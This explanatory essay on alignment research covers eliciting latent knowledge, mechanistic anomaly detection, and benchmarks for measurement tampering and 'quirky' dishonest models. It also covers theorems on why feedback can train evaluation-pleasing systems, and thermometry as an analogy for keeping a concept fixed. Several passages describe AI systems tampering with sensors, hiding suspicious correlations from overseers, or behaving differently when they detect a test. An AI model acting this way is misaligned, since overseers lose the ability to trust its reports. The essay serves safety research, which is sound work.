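2. Describe the regularity in the predictor's output for these situations. It is very specific: millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the cameras' views agree with one another, and the diamond's position hardly changes.
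3. Find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's computation gives rise to this regularity.
4. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, check whether π accounts for that forecast too.

The explanation in step 3 must concern the network's weights and the inputs it receives. Saying that the predictor outputs pictures of a diamond because training made it match reality is not enough, since that would be equally true of a forecast that showed a fake. Suppose the predictor models the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the predicted picture stays the same, but π no longer explains it, because the arrangement of atoms changed. Even an atom-perfect replica would be an anomaly, because atoms normally stay in place when disturbances are too weak to move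 them, and here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

In general, let f be some number computed from the system's output, such as how strongly it forecasts a safe-looking diamond. Over the trusted cases f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x\*, the method asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from whatever normally makes f vary. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, so a strange input may raise no alarm if the system handles it in the normal way, and an ordinary-looking input may raise one.

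This would suit the engineers because it requires no concept of C. They would collect plans for which the system forecast clean meter readings and the laboratory confirmed clean water. If a later forecast of clean readings depended on the meters failing to detect C, they would learn that the readings would be clean for an abnormal reason. They would need a referent for "the normal reason", but would not have to name the abnormal ones.

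However, the trusted cases do not show how specific a reason should be. "The cameras receive light in this pattern" explains every trusted picture of the diamond, but also explains the pictures of the fake. "These atoms never leave their place" rules out the fake, but also rules out a real diamond that a guard knocks over and puts back. The Alignment Research Center considers it plausible to define a robber's action as not stealing the diamond if the action keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason. People can risk using this definition because they already understand theft and would notice if it gave absurd results. The engineers could not check a definition involving C in this way.

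The trusted cases can also mislead in two ways. If the town switches to borehole water, most forecasts may depend on new but harmless reasons, and the engineers would get constant false alarms. If a little C was present throughout the trusted plans without doing visible damage, its effects are part of the normal reason, and the method might not react to C later.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible, so it suggested smaller test problems. In one, two sensors watch cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75) in the Game of Life. In every trusted case, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, has travelled from one to the other. A good method should distinguish these cases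 from those where two separate gliders happen to arrive 200 steps apart, which produce the same sensor readings.

### Trusted cases in experiments

Researchers have tested simpler methods on language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which several measurements check for one outcome. In the trusted cases, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted cases, they may all be positive because the outcome occurred (a *real positive*) or because something interfered with them (a *fake positive*). For untrusted cases, the training data includes the measurements but not the true outcomes. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

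One dataset consists of short computer programs that put a diamond into a simulated vault. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and three measurements check the vault's hardest item, its shiniest item and its printed list of contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but all three checks still succeed, because a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has altered the vault so that the other two checks succeed.

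| Dataset | Trusted cases | Result on untrusted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Programs built from 29 simple templates that never lead to tampering | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor | Stories in simple language, from a smaller set of prompts | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Texts revised under a list of conditions | Texts with a restricted set of conditions | Two techniques beat the baselines |
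| Computer functions with test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer | No technique did much better than the baselines |

One of the better techniques used partial tampering. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive, hoping that complete tampering would leave similar traces. This was the best technique on the stories, but it did much worse than a model trained on the true outcomes. They write that no technique came close to such a model on the diamond dataset, but their summary table shows four that did.

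On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted cases scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. Some feature that correlated with success in the simple stories must have correlated with tampering in the harder ones. Adding more simple stories of the same kind would probably have made the probes rely more on the wrong feature.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used trusted cases to look for a variable inside the model. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. For example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets gave 96 "quirky" models. They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's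 questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The best probing method reached an average AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained to match Bob's errors scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The method therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76.$$

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

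Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained in Alice's contexts could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because the two are the same there. The labels cannot show which one it learned. The two answers differ only in Bob's contexts, where probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The researchers recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe works nearly as well as at the best layer. An overseer could apply this rule using trusted cases alone. But the researchers had reason to adopt it because they could check the probes against the truth in Bob's contexts, which an overseer in the engineers' position could not do.

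Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. The best detectors, fitted without any of Bob's questions, distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. This figure probably overstates how well they detected false answers. On a dataset about book authorship, the models behaved much the same for both names, yet one of these detectors still scored 0.88, so its score may partly reflect the name. An overseer would also have to decide how large a departure should raise an alarm. They note that this may be difficult because honest answers to hard questions also depart from the pattern of the easy ones.

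Further work on these detectors has had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules and found that detectors worked very well on some tasks but not on all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods based on a model's mechanisms did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only its activations. Detection improved when the researchers judged cases in batches instead of one at a time. They did not test whether an adversary could design inputs to evade the detectors. Lie detectors based on activations also did much worse on Cooney's specially trained models, which is another reason not to expect the success with Bob to carry over to systems that hide what they know.

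### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

In all these experiments, the trusted cases fit both the intended subject and an unintended one. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about a similar ambiguity in training a system to be honest. To represent training, they add an evaluator to the causal influence diagram. The evaluator cannot always observe Y, the variable a question is about, so it makes a best guess, E. It gives the system a reward of 1 if the system's answer matches E and 0 otherwise.

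A system is *robustly capable* on a range of situations if its answers earn the highest expected reward in every one of them. A system can achieve this by being an *evaluation simulator*, which always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give. The SmartVault's human simulator is an example, though the evaluator need not be a person.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*. With o for everything the system observes, an evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, somewhere in training,

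$$\arg\max_{y} \Pr(E = y \mid o) \ne \arg\max_{y} \Pr(Y = y \mid o).$$

The left side is the guess the evaluator is most likely to make, and the right side is the most likely value of Y. If they differ, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because it must give the answer on the left to earn the most reward even though the answer on the right is more likely according to its own accurate model.

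Suppose the engineers reward answers about whether a plan is safe, and they approve 60 per cent of the unsafe plans that come with a tidy maintenance log. For such a plan, the system's expected reward is 0.6 if it answers "safe" and 0.4 if it answers "unsafe", so reward favours the false answer. If the engineers instead misjudged a random 10 per cent of plans, the expected reward would be 0.9 for the honest answer and 0.1 for the false one. Mistakes make the false answer more rewarding only when the system can predict that the evaluator will probably be wrong.

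The theorem covers almost all environments in which the system makes one decision and receives one reward, the best answer depends on the state of the world, and the answer affects the reward only directly. The last condition fails if an answer about K determines whether a plan goes ahead and the engineers base the reward on the water that results. The incentive to please the evaluator could still exist in that case, but the theorem would not establish it.

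Christiano and colleagues discuss how trainers could handle such errors. People would need an error rate of about one in a billion to label a billion cases without a mistake, which might be achievable with enough care but would be very expensive. But if a few bad labels were enough to tip training towards a human simulator, those labels would have an unusually large influence on the result. Researchers might find them by looking for that influence, then recheck or discard them.

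Theorem 5.2 supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would be wrong in some situation that training does not include. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favour the same answers throughout training. A system that only aims to agree with the evaluator is robustly capable in training, but it gives a false answer when the evaluator is wrong. If the training strategy is *indifferent*, meaning that it might produce any robustly capable system, it might produce this one.

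The theorem applies only to "indifferent" strategies. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a strategy is indifferent only if, for all the developers know, training could produce either system. The theorem would therefore stop applying to a strategy if someone discovered that it reliably produces honest systems. Their abstract omits this condition and states the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. The theorem also rules out only certainty that a strategy will produce an honest system. It gives no probability for the evaluation simulator, so it is compatible with a strategy that produces an honest system 999 times in 1,000.

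It therefore leaves room for methods that favour one system for reasons other than its answers in training. Mallen and colleagues' choice of layer favours one kind of probe in this way. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator when nobody knows the right answer in any single case. Suppose some of the vault's actions have a feature, X, that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49 per cent chance and a successful defence a 1 per cent chance, independently of each other. The diamond looks safe about half the time. The two reporters would give these overall frequencies:

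| | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | about 6% |

A person who does not understand X sees far more safe-looking videos than she expected. Each could be explained by tampering or by a successful defence, and once she accepts one explanation, she doesn't need the other. The human simulator reproduces her reasoning, so it rarely reports both events together. Trainers could penalise a reporter for this pattern, but Christiano and colleagues also sketch how a dishonest reporter might identify which correlations look suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them.

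### When trusted cases single out one referent

The theorems assume that everyone knows which variable Y is. The engineers need their trusted cases both to establish which variable they are asking about and to help them judge the system's answers. The system could fail to be honest about K, or it could be honest about a condition that matches K only in the trusted cases.

Suppose C and D were both present in all 12 unexplained failures and absent from the other 188 plans. "K" can still have a definite referent, because the engineers defined K as whatever *explains* the failures, not as whatever was present in them. If C spoiled the water while D merely accompanied it, K is C, although nothing in the 200 cases shows this. The June update, which left v responding to D, would then produce the same 30 false reports as under the dated-variable reading. Trusted cases can therefore fix a referent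 without providing enough information to identify it.

The cases fail to fix a single subject if the causal facts do not favour one candidate. C might have caused seven of the failures and D the other five. Or C might produce D, which then spoils the water. Both would then explain the failures, and the definition would not specify which of the two the engineers meant. They could reduce this problem by being more specific, for instance by defining K as the earliest condition in the works without which the 12 failures would not have happened. If the failures had no such condition in common, the definition would at least fail clearly.

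To find out what K is, the engineers need cases in which the candidates differ:

| Case | C | D | Meter readings that usually go with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 unexplained failures | Present | Present | Present |
| A plan that left the water clean | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A clean day on which an engineer loosens a meter cable | Absent | Absent | Present |
| A plan that involves C without D | Present | Absent | Present |

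The overseers can set up the loose-cable case themselves, and if the water stays clean, they can conclude that the readings alone do not spoil it. But without a concept of C or D, they cannot set up the case in the last row and can only hope that their trusted cases include such a plan.

How likely that is depends on how they choose the cases. Suppose C and D differ in 3 per cent of a very large pool of plans, and the engineers draw n plans from it at random. The chance that none of these plans separates C from D is

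$$0.97^{n},$$

which is about 54 per cent for 20 plans, 5 per cent for 100 and 0.2 per cent for 200. Even a long list of rivals would not be a serious obstacle. If a million wrong candidates each differed from the right one in at least 3 per cent of the pool, about 600 random plans would leave at most a 1 per cent chance that any of them still fitted every case. This assumes that the engineers can tell from each outcome whether K was present, which is easier if K always spoils the water than if it does so only in warm weather.

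Trusted cases are rarely a random sample, though. People trust them because they are simple, or because the system had not yet learned to do anything surprising. C and D may differ only in complicated plans that the engineers cannot follow. In that case 600 simple plans would be no better than 20, just as more simple stories would not have helped Roger and colleagues' probes. To get the kind of trusted cases they lack, the engineers would do better to choose a few of the system's strangest plans at random, run them on a small isolated part of the works, and spend weeks investigating what happened.

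The engineers could also use facts of different kinds. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as quarks, and a person who cannot say which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. She knows that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. A few such facts may be enough to pick out diamond, and she can then check the result against anything else she knows about diamonds. If the engineers learned that K appears only after heavy rain, or that boiling the water removes it, they could use one fact to choose among the candidates and another to test the choice. So far they know only that K explains 12 failures, so they have no second kind of fact to test a candidate against.

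## Can other instruments or other systems hold the subject fixed?

The engineers might get a second kind of fact from a second way of detecting K. If v, a chemical test and another company's AI system all picked out the same plans, "K" could refer to whatever all three respond to. An update that changed v would then make it disagree with the other two. But detectors can agree without detecting the same thing, and the engineers have no independent way to observe K and check them, a problem physicists once had with temperature.

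### Thermometers that disagreed

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people learned to put numbers on heat and cold, which they had first known only by touch. A thermometer maker marked the liquid's level at the freezing point of water as 0 and its level at the boiling point as 100, then divided the space between into equal degrees. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, compares three such thermometers:

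| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them that way. To find out which is right between those points, someone would need the law that connects temperature with the height of the liquid. But to test that law, she would already have to know the temperature. Similarly, the engineers can't check how v depends on K without another way to tell when K is present.

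In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should produce a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

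De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. The test was therefore only as reliable as De Luc's assumption, which was disputed.

### What Regnault tested

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test by asking whether thermometers of the *same* type agreed when he varied how they were made. This test requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one must be wrong.

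Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one kind of glass read 354 and mercury in another read 360.5. Air thermometers did much better when Regnault filled two with air at different densities, never differing by more than 0.3 degrees in tests up to about 340. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that this showed only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320. If the thermometers of each type had agreed perfectly among themselves, Regnault's test could not have decided between the types.

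The engineers could run the same kind of test without knowing what K is. They could ask the developers to train the system several more times from different random starting values. In each new network, they would find the direction that best matches v on half of their 1,000 plans, then compare the networks on the other half. If the results differed widely, at least some of these variables could not be tracking K accurately. But close agreement would not show that they track a condition in the pipes, because they might all track the same meter readings.

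### Correcting the measure and the concept in turns

Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, even though he had just discredited them. They measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, which held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use methods they suspect are imperfect to build better ones, which may then correct the originals. NYU's slides repeat his comparison with scratched glasses, through which he can see well enough to notice the scratches.

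The concept of temperature changed along with the instruments. The first instruments earned trust by roughly matching people's sensations, and people later used them to overrule those sensations. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, notes that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to what people feel. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, writes that nobody can answer "What is quantity X?" and "What counts as measuring X?" separately, but scientists can answer them together by refining each answer in light of the other.

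One of Chang's examples shows why such a loop need not go wrong. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. He could have avoided this by bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature beforehand, but that was the temperature he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

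Suppose the mixture alone would be at 60 degrees, and the vessel shifts the result one fifth of the way towards its own temperature. If the vessel starts at 50, and in each later round starts at the previous result, the results are 58, 59.6 and 59.92. The error shrinks to a fifth in each round because each round uses fresh fluids, whose mixture would be at 60 degrees whatever the experimenter believes. In the training loop at the water works, where the system learned from a log of its own answers, the errors grew because nothing from the pipes entered the loop.

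Philosophers disagree about what this kind of progress achieves. Chang holds that scientists can judge it only by virtues such as precision and consistency, not by closeness to the truth. On that view, the engineers could keep making their use of "K" more precise and consistent without learning whether "K" still refers to what it did at the start.

Isaac is more optimistic about agreement on a value between methods with different assumptions. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin worked out Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron in experiments with oil drops, where the same jiggling was a source of noise. Dividing the known charge of a standard amount of electrons by the charge of one gave nearly the same number as Perrin's. Isaac argues that such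 agreement is evidence of a stable feature of the world that does not depend on anyone's interests.

Isaac adds that agreement does not support an assumption that all the methods share. Every method of measuring Avogadro's constant assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement was robust evidence for the constant's value but not, in the same sense, for the existence of particles. He also restricts his argument to numerical measurements, which are less likely to match by chance. Two detectors that each pick out 100 of 1,000 plans at random will agree on about 82 per cent of the plans, because both will leave out most of them. The engineers should therefore look mainly at the plans that at least one detector picks out.

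### Why it worked for thermometers

People could recognise melting ice and boiling water without a thermometer, but even these cases took work. Granados Mateo recounts that De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 degrees before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at a fixed pressure made a better standard than boiling water. The engineers might need to take similar care with their trusted cases, and they have no case of K that everyone can recognise the way people recognise melting ice.

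Heat affects different materials through different processes, so thermometers made of different materials tend to fail in different ways. Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a pair of joined metals that produces a voltage when heated or cooled. All of them gave a freezing point for mercury of around −40 degrees. He could not fully trust any of them, but it would have been a strange coincidence if their separate faults had all produced the same number.

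Agreement among other methods can also count against an instrument. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU's slides, Chang considers the methods of Wedgwood's critics just as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

Most importantly, a thermometer has no aims and does not adapt to the test. Mercury expands by the same amount whether or not anyone is comparing it with air. If Regnault had adjusted his air thermometers until their readings matched, he would have learned only about his adjustments from the match. Training does adjust AI systems this way, changing them until their outputs earn a reward. If developers reward two systems for agreeing about K, the agreement stops being evidence about K. A system might also behave differently when its inputs contain signs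 of a test, or give a false answer to serve some aim.

Tal doubts that iteration will work as well for well-being questionnaires as it did for physical quantities, partly because ethical judgements affect what such a questionnaire should measure. The same could be true of words that overseers care about, such as "harm". "K" is closer to temperature if it refers to a film in a pipe, and closer to well-being if it means "whatever is bad for the town's water".

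### Do different networks form the same categories?

Another AI system would be a more promising second instrument if capable systems tended to divide up the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly do. Pictures and text both record the same reality, they argue, so networks trained on either will move towards the same statistical model of it. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

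To compare two networks, they used pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the k other pictures that a vision model represents as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how far the lists overlap. Writing $N_i$ and $M_i$ for the two lists for item i, the score over n items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i \cap M_i|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means the lists are always identical. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

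*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the average score for two unrelated networks as k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for lists of 10 items out of 1,024. At that list length, a score of 0.16 means that the networks share between one and two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. This overlap is well above chance but far short of a shared set of categories.

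Gröger and colleagues also found that some other measures of similarity had exaggerated the convergence, because larger networks score higher on them even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what score chance would produce. After the correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them.

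You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement is not confined to close neighbours. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and found that the networks increasingly shared the same links, though they agreed much less on the links' lengths. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the evidence to networks trained to predict an environment, reporting that they moved towards a shared structure although they had started from different vision models.

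*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) raises a more serious criticism for the engineers. It found that vision and language models agreed less about an item's few nearest neighbours when the collection grew from 1,024 items to millions. Two models that handle the same kind of data still agreed about as well as before. In a small collection, both models may put two pictures of dogs together because there are no other dogs. With millions of items, there are many dogs to choose from, and the models often differ on which are most alike.

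C and D differ in only 30 of the 1,000 plans, and two networks could agree about nearly everything at the works but classify those 30 plans differently. Networks trained on the same kind of data are the most likely to agree at that level of detail, but they are also the most likely to share faults.

### When two agents' variables must match

John Wentworth and David Lorell have approached the same question through a theorem. Suppose two agents make identical predictions about two groups of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explains them with its own hidden variable. Call the first agent's variable Λ and the second agent's variable M. The theorem uses two conditions that a variable might meet:

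- *Redundancy*: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is $X_2$ alone.
- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the variable, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$.

A variable that meets both is a *natural latent*. If Λ is redundant and M mediates, then M determines Λ. To see why, write the redundancy of Λ as

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Given a value of M, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. So each value of M allows just one value of Λ. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

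At the water works, let $X_1$ be the readings from the eastern main and $X_2$ those from the western main. Suppose C leaves unmistakable traces in both. If another company's system makes the same predictions, and its variables explain every correlation between the two sets of readings, then it must contain information that determines whether C is present. This is true even if nobody at either company has the concept of C.

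If C affects only the eastern main, however, the western readings do not reveal it and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even where the guarantee applies, the other system may spread the information over many variables instead of keeping it in one like v. The theorem also does not apply to the engineers, since they predict the readings less well than the system does. Because a redundant variable is one that the observations determine, a bacterial film and a mineral deposit that cause identical readings count as the same thing.

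According to one argument about the SmartVault, people can get latent knowledge out of a system only to the extent that its categories overlap with ours. However alien the predictor is, everyone assumes that it knows about the diamond. But if "diamond" were not a simple and useful category for the predictor as well as for people, nothing in its computation would distinguish translating what it knows from simulating what people believe. People would then already need all the predictor's knowledge to define the translator.

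The argument is plausible for a reporter that has to answer in the owner's words. But two agents can track the same thing in very different ways and for different purposes. A harbour pilot might follow a ship by radar, while an insurer follows it through port records. The engineers are worse off than either, because they have no category for C, but they could acquire one. When grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, they seemed to learn ideas that originated in the network. So the argument gives the engineers a reason to try to learn what C is, but it doesn't show that "K" refers to nothing until they do.

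### The same wrong answer

If the engineers find a variable like v in another company's system, they still have to ask why it is there. Suppose they think it equally likely that v tracks a condition in the pipes and that it reflects a quirk of the training data. A real condition would produce a matching variable in the other system with a probability of 90 per cent. A quirk would do so with a probability of 5 per cent if the two systems trained on unrelated data, but 80 per cent if they trained on much the same data. After finding a match, the engineers should give the real condition a probability of

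$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.05}\approx 95\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8}\approx 53\%.$$

In the second case they have learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but several studies have measured how often language models give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. With three wrong options to choose from, random answers would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models matched 97 per cent of the time. Wrong answers tended to match more often between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

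*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, fewer than the best single model, at 90.5 per cent. An overseer without an answer key would not know which model was best.

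*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.771, against 0.1 to 0.3 usually reported for human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as good as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. Three such models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Some of the models' correlation may come from the questions, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model, but if more accurate models share more errors, newer ones may be no more independent.

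These studies use questions that people understand and whose answers they can grade. With K, no one could tell whether systems that agreed had made the same discovery or the same error. If K were defined as whatever most systems output, the errors they shared would simply count as correct.

Other systems are more useful for noticing a change. Suppose v and its counterpart in another company's system have the same fault. If an update in June changes only v, the two will stop agreeing, and the engineers will see that something has changed. For this purpose, shared faults matter less than whether the systems change together. Unlike a frozen copy, a system with a different history might also reveal a fault that v already had in April.

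The engineers should therefore pay more attention to differences in what the systems measure than to who built them. The same loose cable will affect a second system that reads the same meters, but it would not affect one that analyses water samples under a microscope. That system might also distinguish a film from a mineral deposit.

### Another model as interpreter

The engineers could also ask a second model to explain v. *Activation oracles*, introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An engineer could give such a model the activations from a plan with a high v and ask what they represent. The second model would write the description, so any tendency of the working system to reassure the engineers about K would not automatically affect it.

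But training an oracle requires activations that someone already knows how to describe correctly, and nobody knows the correct description of C. The oracle may therefore give the closest description it has learned. If it answered "a bacterial film" and the working system gave the same answer, the two answers might not be independent, because both models probably learned about water pipes from much the same text. The engineers would do best to treat the oracle's answer as a suggestion about where to look in the pipes.

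### Changing the pipes and watching v

The engineers can set v to a high value in a copy of the system to learn how v affects the plans. They can also change something in the pipes and watch v to learn what it responds to in the world. Like Regnault when he heated a bath, they can produce the differences they want to study instead of waiting for them.

They can't add C to clean water to see whether v rises, or remove it to see whether v falls, because they don't know what to add or remove. But they can make changes they do understand, such as heating the water, closing a valve or scrubbing a pipe, and see whether any of them affects v.

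Suppose they choose 10 of the next 20 days at random and scrub the inside of the eastern main on those days. On the other 10 days they open the main and close it again without scrubbing. They make the same entry in the system's log each time, so v cannot change because the log reports the scrubbing. v is high on 2 of the 10 days with scrubbing and 9 of the 10 without. If scrubbing made no difference, random choice would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction only about 3 times in 1,000.

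The engineers now have a new description of K, "whatever scrubbing removes from the eastern main that raises v". If the main has 64 sections and C is in only one of them, they could also locate C by scrubbing half the sections, checking whether v falls, and repeating the test on the half that contains C. They would find the section after six rounds and could examine scrapings from it under a microscope. Galle similarly used Le Verrier's calculations to decide where to point his telescope.

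A quirk of the training data could lead two systems to share a variable, but a quirk alone would not easily explain why v falls when someone scrubs a pipe. However, scrubbing removes film, mineral and rust together, so the engineers would need further treatments to separate their effects, such as an acid that dissolves the mineral and leaves the film. Scrubbing also changes the meter readings, so v might still be about the readings. And if C is a combination of conditions, such as slow flow in warm water, it isn't in any one section, and closing a valve to look for C might create or remove it.

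The engineers' concepts also limit which treatments they try. They tried scrubbing because they know things grow in pipes. If none of their treatments affected C, they could run experiments for years and see v rise and fall for no reason they could find. Trying many treatments at random would help, but it would also produce more false leads. With 300 ineffective treatments, a result as striking as theirs would turn up by chance about once, so they would have to repeat any promising experiment.

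Once a treatment works, the engineers can use it to check for a change of subject. If scrubbing removes C but not D, it will lower v in the frozen April copy but not in the updated system, and they will know that the two versions respond to different things in the pipes. They could repeat the experiment after every update, as a laboratory rechecks its thermometers in melting ice. Unlike a thermometer, though, a system that keeps training could learn to recognise the days of the test, so the engineers would have to vary how they carry it out.
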